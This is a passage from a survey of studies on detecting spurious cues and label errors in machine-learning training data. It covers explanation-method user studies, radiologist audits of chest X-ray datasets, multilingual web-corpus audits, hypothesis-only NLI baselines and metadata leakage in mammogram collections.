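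Participants gave the classifier trained on planted backgrounds a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the kind of heat map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound classifier and 1 or 2 for one trained on random labels. With one kind of heat map, the background classifier's average rating was slightly higher than the sound one's, 3.05 against 2.81. Participants relied mainly on the predictions, which are obviously wrong after training on random labels. A classifier that uses backgrounds can still predict the breeds correctly if the test photographs have the same backgrounds, as they did here. All participants saw heat maps, so the study cannot show what they would have noticed without them.

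Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control group that saw only predictions. They also told some participants, but not others, about possible unintended cues. The 200 participants included 51 machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. Participants again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5.

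| Shown with the predictions | Uninformed: sound classifier | Uninformed: classifier using the cue | Informed: sound classifier | Informed: classifier using the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The median rating of the defective classifier fell below the middle of the scale only among informed participants who saw concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can reveal a visible cue if the user already knows what it is, and that none of the methods worked for uninformed users.

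The ratings are weak evidence that the information helped. With concept scores, the defective classifier's median rating was one point below the sound one's whether or not people had been informed. Informed participants rated both classifiers one point lower than uninformed participants did, which looks more like general suspicion than better detection. In the control group, informed people rated the defective classifier above the sound one. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and a recommendation to sell is only an indirect measure of whether someone noticed a cue.

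The case for prior knowledge is stronger in the tests Adebayo and colleagues ran on the explanation methods without human participants. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images, including hand X-rays used to estimate a child's age. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if, when they added the cue to images it had put in other classes, it moved more than 85% of them into the class with the planted cue.

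TCAV, the method behind the concept scores, requires a user to choose a concept and supply example images of it, then measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to that concept. When the researchers tested the tag, the scores showed that the classifier relied on it. When they tested only ordinary anatomy, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the scores of the sound and defective classifiers, so a user who hadn't thought of the tag would have had no warning.

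Knowing about the blur in advance was not enough to detect it. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the planted cue, using a similarity score on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. On hand X-rays, the four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 with the tag, but between 0.13 and 0.21 with the blur. Concept scores also failed to detect the blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically. The published ratings from the 200 participants are not broken down by type of cue, so this contrast applies only to the tools. The heat maps also often highlighted the tag for classifiers that did not use it.

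Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested warnings on about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them participants in a university bootcamp. The engineers wrote programs to predict people's maths scores from biographical details. Some got a representative training sample, and the others got one with realistic selection problems. Of those with the flawed sample, some got no warning, some got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and some got the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting such samples.

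The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it. The researchers measured the finished programs, so an engineer who noticed the problem but failed to fix it would look the same as one who never noticed. Still, the result suggests that a general warning is of little use without a specific method for acting on it.

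### Looking at training data without a model's scores

No published experiment appears to have measured how many specialists find a cue planted in raw training data. Radiologists have discovered confounds while browsing real datasets, but nobody knows how many they missed. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), people read and search raw fine-tuning examples and then rate how surprising the trained model's behaviour is, which is a different task from finding a planted cue.

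The closest experiments with a planted cue used lay people. In three experiments, reported in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) showed 769 people a prototype system for recognising emotions and examples of its training photographs. In some versions, the happy faces were white and the unhappy ones were Black. In others, all the faces were white. The third experiment also included the reverse pairings and a version in which race and emotion were unrelated.

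Most participants reported no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Participants were much more likely to perceive bias when they saw the system make more mistakes on Black faces. Black participants noticed the skewed training data more often than white participants did, particularly when all the unhappy faces were Black. A team of inspectors with different backgrounds may therefore notice more than one whose members have similar backgrounds.

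A pairing of race with emotion is easy to see once somebody points it out, so this result is worse than the one for the coloured animals. But the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. A participant who noticed the pattern in the photographs without realising that a model would learn from it would have given the same answer as someone who saw nothing. The experiment therefore cannot separate poor observation from ignorance of how training works, and machine-learning specialists would not share that ignorance. The difference hardly matters for a safeguard, because an inspector has to notice the pattern and also realise that a model would learn from it.

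Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested specialists on raw images, though with natural cues instead of planted ones. They mixed photographs from three large web collections and asked 20 researchers with a machine-learning background to name the source of 100 images each. Participants could browse labelled training images freely and had no time limit. They were right 45.4% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 84.7% for a neural network. The 14 participants with experience in computer vision research did no better than the others.

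The participants found some real patterns. Three mentioned white backgrounds as a sign of the DataComp collection, which Liu and He consider a usable cue. Six associated pictures of people with YFCC, but all three collections contain many pictures of people. Imperceptible traces, such as those left by file compression, are unlikely to explain most of the network's advantage, because networks still scored between 75% and 81% when Liu and He trained them on images that had all been blurred, given added noise or shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

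An inspector's task is easier than naming the source of a single image. Someone who notices that one collection is full of white backgrounds has found something worth investigating, even if they can't tell which collection most individual images came from. The low score is therefore stronger evidence that people miss some differences between datasets than that they miss all of them.

Part of the network's advantage came from the number of examples. Trained on 10,000 unaltered images per collection, it scored 43.2%, slightly below the human average. With a million per collection, or three million in total, it reached 76.8%, but no person can browse that many photographs. Accuracy also rose when Liu and He randomly cropped, altered and blended the training images, which makes them harder to memorise. With that change, the network scored 72.4% using only 10,000 images per collection.

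## What expert readers found in real datasets

Specialists who look through real datasets have found serious faults that the creators had not reported. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, audited two public X-ray collections this way. The first, ChestXray14, holds 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center. A program assigned its labels by searching the radiologists' reports for keywords. The second, MURA, holds 40,561 X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands from Stanford Hospital, where radiologists marked each study as normal or abnormal while writing their usual report.

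### One radiologist and two collections

Oakden-Rayner first browsed about 100 random images per label to learn what the labels seemed to mean and where they went wrong. He then relabelled a separate set of images. For ChestXray14, he took 50 films per label, about 700 in all, and checked only whether each film showed the finding its label named. He applied a permissive rule, which accepted any label the film could plausibly support, and a clinical rule, which was closer to what a radiologist would write in practice.

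| Label in ChestXray14 | Correct, permissive rule | Correct, clinical rule | Figure published by the dataset's creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
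| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

All the figures are positive predictive values. With 50 films per label, each of Oakden-Rayner's could be off by up to 14 percentage points, but the gaps between the columns for cardiomegaly, atelectasis and effusion are larger. The creators tested their program on a different collection, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Both sets of figures could also be right, because a label can match the report and still be wrong about the film. Radiologists leave out findings that are already known or that don't matter to the doctor who ordered the X-ray, and they sometimes write only that nothing has changed since the last report.

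### The chest drains

Of the labels in the table, pneumothorax comes closest to its published accuracy, but 80% of the films with this label showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Many of these films showed no other sign of the condition, because the treatment had worked and the lung had expanded again. A model trained on such films could score well by detecting tubes, and would then be least reliable on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

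Among films without a drain, only 60% of the pneumothorax labels were correct. This figure is uncertain. If four in five of the 50 relabelled films had drains, only about ten did not, and six correct labels out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. The share of films with drains is more reliable, because a radiologist later labelled the drains in a whole test set and again found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

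Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) report that count in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They also tested a model trained on ChestXray14, whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Label errors may explain part of this gap, since labels are less accurate on films without drains, and a correct reading is scored as wrong when the label is wrong. The gap was smaller in later work. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports 0.840 and 0.812 for a newer model.

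A model's false alarms are more direct evidence that it relies on drains. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), films with drains made up 40% of a pneumothorax detector's false positives, compared with the 16% expected if drains played no role. The share fell to 19% after developers targeted the problem, which they could do because someone had already identified drains as a confound.

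It is less clear how Oakden-Rayner first noticed the drains. According to the audit, he found them through exploratory viewing of the images. According to the follow-up, he noticed them while reviewing a model's mistakes, because so many of the cases it missed had no drain. If the second account is complete, the discovery is stronger evidence for expert reading guided by a trained model than for reading raw data before training.

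Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the drains automatically. They grouped the pneumothorax films by the model's internal representations and compared a group with many model errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. An algorithm can therefore separate the films, though a person still has to interpret the groups. The same method found no useful separation in MURA.

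### What the reader had to know

Most people could see the drain in these films, but the expert knew that it is a treatment, that a treated lung may look normal, and that a hospital has little use for a detector of patients it has already treated. ChestXray14 has no field for drains, so an automated screen of its recorded attributes could not have tested for them.

Emphysema usually means damage to the air sacs of the lungs, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin. The keyword search did not separate the two, and 86% of the films labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin. To notice the error, a reader has to know both meanings and recognise both conditions on a film. Pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration are all labels for cloudy areas in the lung, and Oakden-Rayner could find no visible reason why a film had received one of them rather than another.

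In MURA, he relabelled 714 randomly chosen studies without seeing the original labels. The original labels were "abnormal" for 92% of the studies with fractures but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. The Stanford team that created the dataset suggested privately that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. The team had also manually reviewed the reports of 100 abnormal studies and found degenerative joint disease in 35, which gave the impression that the labels covered it. However, they had not reviewed the studies labelled normal, which contained the missed cases.

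Expert inspection did not explain every discrepancy. In MURA, Oakden-Rayner found an unexpected number of shoulders labelled abnormal that looked normal to him, and he found no clear pattern when he went back to those films. Expert viewing also does not help with cues outside the picture, such as mammography files whose dimensions reveal the label.

### Two radiologists, two answers

An audit by one reader treats that reader's judgement as the truth. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two board-certified radiologists to mark whether they agreed with the labels on the same 240 films. Half came from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection, and half from Stanford's CheXpert. In both collections, a program had derived the labels from reports. Each half had 20 films for each of six labels.

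The two radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and with 49% and 50% in CheXpert. Neither agreed with more than 40% of the pneumothorax labels in either dataset. They agreed with between 75% and 85% of the "no finding" labels. Those labels are much more common in the full datasets than in this sample, so the overall share of correct labels is probably higher in the full datasets.

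The radiologists gave opposite verdicts on 24 of the MIMIC-CXR films and 23 of the CheXpert films, or about one in five. In 40 of these 47 cases, one accepted the label while the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the finding. The exact rate is uncertain because other counts in the same study imply 35 and 19 opposite verdicts instead. Whether a label for a subtle finding counts as an error can therefore depend on who reads the film.

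Using more readers does not remove the problem. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 CheXpert test films that five radiologists labelled independently. All five agreed that atelectasis was present in 32 films and absent in 200. They disagreed on the other 268, more than half of the set.

Rafferty and Rajan also compared the disputed labels with the original reports. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 films, and on 64 of these the report supported the radiologist. The program often missed negations, so a report that ruled out pneumonia could produce the label "pneumonia". Someone who cannot read X-rays could find such errors by comparing labels with reports, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the Vietnamese films.

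That comparison cannot reveal findings that the reports leave out. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, had radiologists review 2,160 studies from MIMIC-CXR. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them, only 14 of which had the label "cardiomegaly". Of the missed cases, 55 had reports stating that the heart was not enlarged, and the other 1,011 had reports that did not mention enlargement.

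The label was nevertheless correct in 14 of the 16 studies that had it, a positive predictive value of 87.5%. An auditor who checks only films with a given label, as Oakden-Rayner did for ChestXray14, would have rated this label highly. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists accepted 80% and 95% of the cardiomegaly labels they saw in the same dataset.

The rate of 14 in 1,080 probably does not hold for MIMIC-CXR as a whole. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues built their sample by matching patients with and without enlarged hearts. It contains only 16 studies with the label, while Rafferty and Rajan's selection from the same collection contains 5,737 films with it. The sample is more useful for understanding why labels miss cases than for estimating how often they do.

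### A hundred lines per language

Checking text for obvious faults takes less training. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 single-language or translated collections from five datasets used to train language and translation models. The volunteers read 100 random lines from each collection, or every line if there were fewer. They marked each line as correct, a wrong translation, the wrong language or not language at all, and divided the correct lines into natural sentences, short phrases and boilerplate.

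Fifteen of the samples contained no correct lines, and 87 were less than half correct. If none of the 100 lines in a sample are correct, the rule of three limits the usable share of the collection to about 3%, so 100 lines are enough to justify rejecting it. In mC4, a large web dataset, much of the text labeled Hawaiian is Twi, a language of Ghana. WikiMatrix, which pairs sentences from different language editions of Wikipedia, was less than half correct in 19 of the 20 languages audited. The paired sentences often had the same structure but stated different facts. For example, an English sentence naming the British prime minister was paired with a Dutch one naming the Dutch prime minister.

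Volunteers who did not know a language looked up words, searched for the sentences online and checked the web pages they came from. To test how reliable this was, a non-speaker repeated some of the speakers' annotations. On OSCAR, another web dataset, the non-speaker and the speakers chose the same label 98% of the time. On CCAligned, a set of translated sentences, they agreed 79% of the time on whether a line was correct, ranging from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara. Only 6% of the Bambara lines were correct, so a reader could do well by rejecting nearly everything. The Turkish lines were harder to judge because 45% of them were correct. Non-speakers can therefore identify a dataset that is almost entirely bad, but they are less reliable when the quality is mixed.

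These faults had gone largely unreported because the worst collections are small. The average mC4 language was 72% correct, but weighting languages by size raises the figure to 93%. A random line from the whole dataset has a 63% chance of coming from one of its eight largest languages, which are all nearly perfect, so a reader has to sample each language separately to find the bad ones.

Automatic filters were a poor substitute for manual inspection at the time. Kreutzer and colleagues ran a language-identification model over the CCAligned samples that were less than half correct. Filtering raised the median share of correct lines from 14% to 44%, but recall, the share of good lines kept, fell by 77.5%.

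### What later corpora changed

Creators of later web corpora added filters and began inspecting samples themselves. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes word lists used to remove pages written in a related, larger language, and an audit in which native speakers of three small languages labelled 2,000 random documents. *GlotCC* (2024) reports that its creators checked up to 20 pages in each of 653 languages and found that, on average, 93% of the text was in the right language. They excluded languages they could not identify, which probably raised the figure.

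For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), Oepen, Arefev and colleagues had native or fluent speakers inspect text in 23 languages from a corpus of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In 19 of the languages, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of text in the wrong language was at most 6%. But between 66% and 75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian, and between 19% and 31% of the Asturian documents were not in Asturian. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) had already reported a figure of 31% for Asturian from an inspection of the previous release. The creators knew about the problem and had published it, but had not fixed it in the new release.

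Kreutzer and colleagues chose languages according to which annotators were available, and did not include Lombard, which is spoken in northern Italy. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) applied the same method to Lombard with one native speaker. Only 12% of the Lombard sample from HPLT 3.0 was usable. The figure was 1% for NLLB, which lists 8.7 million pairs of Lombard and English sentences.

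Large faults can also remain in better-resourced languages with better filters. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) found that 5.3% of the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 came from a network of sites publishing machine-generated text. Stricter filter thresholds would still have let 87% of these documents through. A random sample of 300 Slovak documents would contain about 16 from this network, so a Slovak speaker could probably have found the problem in an afternoon.

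### How much the readers missed

None of these audits can show what share of the faults it found, because none had a complete list to check against. Šuppa and colleagues come closest, because they searched the same corpus in several ways. They gave a language model tools to explore the corpus freely in three runs, and had the same model read four fixed samples without those tools. A native speaker then labelled documents from the results. The free searches led to three confirmed kinds of defect and the fixed samples to four, but only two kinds appeared on both lists. Each approach missed at least one kind that the other found, and both may have missed more. Two human readers could compare independent lists in the same way.

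Many of the judgements also come from a single person. One reader relabelled the ChestXray14 and MURA samples, one annotated the Lombard text and one checked the Slovak findings. Readers can disagree widely when a category is vague. In Oepen and colleagues' study, one Czech annotator marked 34% of texts as "unnatural" and another marked 1%. Whether text is in the wrong language is less a matter of opinion, so those results are more trustworthy.

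The datasets in published audits are not a representative sample. An outside auditor who finds nothing wrong has little to publish, while creators who inspect their own data have a reason to report good results. Kreutzer and colleagues concentrated on the smallest collections because they expected the worst quality there, so their 87 poor samples out of 205 do not mean that 42% of web corpora are mostly unusable. To estimate how often expert reading uncovers a serious fault, auditors would need to choose datasets at random and publish all the results.

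## Predicting the label from inputs that should not reveal it

A partial-input test can reveal cues that people miss when they check labels one example at a time. The auditor removes the part of each example that the task depends on. If a classifier can still predict the labels, the remaining part must contain a cue.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in four steps. The auditor chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a classifier from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. The auditor then compares the result with the score expected from guessing. For accuracy, the usual comparison is the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. For AUC, it is 0.5.

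The result can depend on the choice of measure. In the example with two hospitals, suppose the auditor keeps only the corners of the films. Of the 2,000 films, 1,580 show no pneumonia, so always answering "healthy" is right 79% of the time. A classifier that sees only the stamp can't be more accurate than that, because only 40% of the stamped films show pneumonia and "healthy" is still the best answer for them. The corners therefore look harmless if the auditor measures accuracy. But the same classifier has an AUC of about 0.79, because it gives stamped films a higher score.

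### Sentences written by crowd workers

Natural language inference suits this test because the label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. In SNLI, the premise is a caption and the hypothesis is a sentence that a crowd worker wrote for it. The hypothesis alone should not reveal the label.

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies text by its words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with a baseline of 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection covering more genres, it scored 53.9% on genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. Unlike the word-level z-test, this method does not need a list of features to check,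 because the classifier learns which ones predict the label.

To find the cause, Gururangan and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with each label. Entailed hypotheses often contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", probably because workers replaced "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with something broader. Neutral ones have details that the caption neither confirms nor rules out, such as "tall", "sad" or "first". The words associated with contradiction include negations, "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

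Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether models that see both sentences benefit from these cues. They called a test pair "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it did not. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap probably overstates that reliance, because pairs with wrong or disputed labels are also more likely to be hard. The best model was still right on most of the hard pairs, so it had learned more than the artifacts.

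### What the human checks had covered

Human workers had already checked every one of those SNLI test pairs. Bowman and colleagues sent all 20,000 development and test pairs, and some of the training pairs, to four more workers each, who saw five pairs at a time and chose a label for each. The researchers found random guessing in an early batch, so they deleted that batch and restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. The majority label matched the original author's label for 91% of the pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced MultiNLI, describes the same procedure with an added incentive. The researchers labelled 1% of the pairs themselves and paid workers a dollar for each matching answer.

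Both checks covered only the labels, so nobody was assigned to sort the hypotheses by label and compare the groups. Bowman and colleagues came close when they plotted the lengths of all the hypotheses together and noted that they cluster around seven words. Gururangan and colleagues later showed that length is a cue by plotting a separate line for each label. During collection, Bowman and colleagues had also noticed the crudest form of the problem, a few workers reusing one sentence for many captions, and added a warning to the workers' instructions, but they had not noticed the general problem.

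### Ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network. The accuracies below are for test sets, except those for MultiNLI, which are for development data.

| Dataset | Approximate number of pairs | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
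| MultiNLI | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier beat the baseline on six datasets, with the largest relative gains on the two whose hypotheses crowd workers had written on request. On the other four, it gave every example the most common label. Those four are also the smallest, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn a cue. In ADD-1, where 85% of the pairs have the same label, a real cue might also not change the best guess, like the stamp in the example with two hospitals. The classifier probably missed a cue in SICK. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and the overlap between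 the two sentences strongly predicted SICK's labels.

A high score does not reveal what the cue is, so Poliak and colleagues had to read examples from the FN+ dataset to find out. A program made the FN+ sentences by replacing one word with a possible paraphrase, which can turn "the way the system works" into "the road the system works". No single words explained the classifier's success, so the researchers read 200 sentences and marked whether each was grammatical. Among sentences that were entailed, 88% of those classified correctly were grammatical, compared with 68% of those classified incorrectly. Among sentences that were not entailed, 38% of those classified as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of the rest. The classifier had apparently learned to treat bad grammar as a sign that the meaning had changed. A few hours of reading was enough to suggest this cue once the test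 had shown that there was something to explain.

The signal in SPR may not be a defect. Many of the dataset's hypotheses state that someone or something in an event was sentient, or was aware of what happened. The classifier correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the same claim about a campaign. On this dataset, it beat the best published result for models that read both sentences. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this signal from a quirk of wording because it reflects how the world is. Such a dataset is still a poor test of whether a model can use the premise.

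*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, shows a language model only the answer options and asks it to pick one and guess the missing question. It then compares the guess with the real question. If they match, the model may have worked out the answer by legitimate reasoning from the options, so a correct pick is weaker evidence of a careless giveaway.

### Data written by language models

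Many developers now use language models to write training data they would once have bought from crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's original instructions to several models from 2023 and had them write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. They read 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowd workers'. Someone checking the labels would therefore rate GPT-4 and the crowd workers about equal.

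*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* reports that a classifier given only the hypotheses scored 96% on GPT-4's data and 72% on SNLI, which was written by crowd workers. It scored 91% on data from Llama 2 and 86% on data from Mistral, whose labels were less accurate. A classifier limited to ten words was right more than 60% of the time on each of the three models' data, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

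Readers could hardly overlook some of these cues. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total, so a random sample of 300 pairs would contain it about 22 times. Feng and colleagues' claim that inspecting individual examples "cannot catch artifacts", because these are visible only in aggregate, fits most of the weaker cues in SNLI but is too strong for a phrase this common.

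Other cues came from the instructions. The sample answer for a false sentence was "The pets are sitting on a couch", and both "sitting" and "couch" signal contradiction in Mistral's data. In SNLI, 81% of hypotheses containing "couch" are contradictions, so people seem to have copied the example too. The comparison between people and models is not entirely fair, because Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and the models never saw the later warning against reusing sentences.

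Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for giveaways in advance, as they describe in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*. At the self-driving company Zoox, they built multiple-choice questions about ten-second overhead videos of traffic, such as which manoeuvre a certain car performs. A language model, Gemini 2.5, wrote the correct answer and the three wrong ones. The team confirmed that the correct answer was equally likely to be in any position, and inspected a random subset of the questions by hand for obvious textual clues such as length or jargon.

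They then gave the questions to three existing models without the video. These scored between 29.6% and 38.1%, somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. They also trained a small model on the questions with the videos, which raised its accuracy to 93.8%. When they blanked out the video at test time, it still scored 91.9% on questions that did not offer "not visible" as an option. Before training, it had scored 23.4% on those questions.

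A cue that is nearly useless to a model that has not trained on the data can therefore be almost enough for a model that has to predict the label. A person reading a random subset is probably more like the first model, because they have seen few answered questions and had no reason to learn how Gemini words a correct answer. Unlike in the usual procedure, the model trained on complete examples and the video was removed only at the end. The result is therefore direct evidence that the model relied on the wording, not only that the wording contained a cue.

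Kulgod and colleagues fixed the problem by taking the wrong options from the correct answers to questions about other videos, so every option came from the same process. A model trained on the new questions scored 27.9% without the video. With the video, the same training method now reached only 75.7%, although training more of the network and changing how the options were presented to it raised this to 92.1%.

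### Mammograms and their files

A medical image also comes with information that has nothing to do with the disease, such as its dimensions and its place in a list. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) ran tests, which they call controls, to see whether such information predicts the diagnosis in six public collections of mammograms. The geometry control gives a classifier only an image's width, height, total pixels and proportions. The texture control resizes all images to the same dimensions, then uses four numbers that describe sharpness and contrast across the whole image. A third control uses only the sub-collection a patient belongs to, and a fourth uses only the serial number in the patient's identifier.

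Under their rule, if a control's AUC exceeds 0.60, the project stops until somebody has investigated the dataset. When a control scored near chance, repeating it on different splits of the data typically changed its AUC by about 0.02 or less, so 0.60 is well beyond that variation. The researchers left the classifier at its default settings so that nobody could accuse them of tuning it to fail a dataset. They also report how well age predicts the diagnosis, but never stop a project over it, because age and cancer are associated in the patients themselves.

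| Collection | What the classifier received | AUC | Chosen before seeing results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, the team's own copy | Image dimensions | 1.0000 | No, an improvised check |
| KAU-BCMD, public archive | Image dimensions | 0.979 | Control yes, averaging rule no |
| CMMD, both parts | Texture | 0.628 | Yes |
| CMMD, both parts | Sub-collection | 0.775 | No |
| CMMD, first part | Image dimensions | 0.500 | Yes |
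| CMMD, first part | Texture | 0.581 | Yes |
| CMMD, first part | Patient serial number | 0.9926 | No |
| CBIS-DDSM, pooled | Image dimensions | 0.654 | Control yes, averaging rule no |

Three radiologists had annotated and reviewed KAU-BCMD, a mammogram collection from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Its labels are ratings on the scale radiologists use for breast images, and the test compared normal images with suspicious ones. In the team's own copy, 1,552 of the 1,865 normal images measure 2816 by 3584 pixels, while nearly all the suspicious ones are far smaller, and no suspicious image has the same dimensions as a normal one. The classes share no dimensions in the public archive either. The classifier's score is slightly lower there only because four suspicious images from one patient have a width that was absent from its training data.

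Both groups look like ordinary views of a whole breast when shown at the same size on a screen, so a radiologist judging the anatomy would have no reason to suspect a problem. Sorting the files by size would reveal it at once. Resizing the images, a standard step before training, did not solve the problem, because texture alone still gave an AUC of 0.847 in the resized public archive. Toufah and colleagues think the two groups were exported or cropped differently, but could not confirm this.

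All the images in CMMD, a Chinese collection, have the same dimensions, so the geometry control could only return 0.5. The texture control failed narrowly, which led the researchers to examine the collection's two parts. They found that 51% of the breasts in the first part have cancer, compared with 98% in the second. CMMD's creators had described the two parts in their paper, so a careful reader could have questioned the split without using a classifier.

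The team then kept only the first part, which passed both the geometry and the texture controls, as the corrected dataset. They later found that the serial number predicted cancer almost perfectly. The list runs in long stretches of a single diagnosis, and three consecutive tenths of it contain no cancers. An image classifier receives only pixels, so it could exploit this ordering only if the images also changed with the numbering, for example because the hospital's equipment changed partway through the list. The researchers did not test for this.

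The team made several of the study's decisions after it had results. It wrote its rule because of what it found when it checked its own copy of KAU-BCMD. It set the 0.60 limit before testing CMMD, but recorded it in an internal document rather than a public registry. It added the sub-collection control after the texture control had failed, and the serial-number control after the first part of CMMD had passed. It also decided only afterwards to judge the later datasets by their average over 20 random splits.

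That last decision matters most for CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned films. On the official splits, its two halves score 0.588 and 0.563, and both pass. Dimensions are also a less convincing control for this dataset, because the scans are cropped to the breast and their dimensions may partly reflect its size. The results for KAU-BCMD and the combined parts of CMMD are more secure, because both would fail at any limit from 0.55 to 0.75.

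The other three collections passed, but two were tested with only the geometry control and the third with only two controls. Toufah and colleagues did not measure how much any of these cues would harm a trained model. All three researchers work for a company that develops mammography software, and two are named on a patent application for this kind of check. Others can easily verify the link between dimensions and diagnosis in KAU-BCMD by listing the file sizes in the public archive.

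### When the classifier finds nothing

Feng and colleagues built a dataset to show that a classifier can fail to predict the label from one sentence even when the data contain an unintended cue. They added a code letter to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F). A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral, and the pairings for C and E are arranged so that every letter occurs with all three labels. Neither letter helps a classifier that sees only one sentence, but together they reveal the label to a classifier that sees both, without it having to understand either sentence.

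Feng and colleagues also found a natural cue of this kind in SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, correcting 15% of its previous errors. Given "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", the improved classifier correctly answered "contradiction". Children who face a camera in these captions are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues regard this as an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person, though the answer could also be called a reasonable guess about photographs. Gururangan and colleagues give a clearer example, which no test on only one of the two sentences can detect. Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

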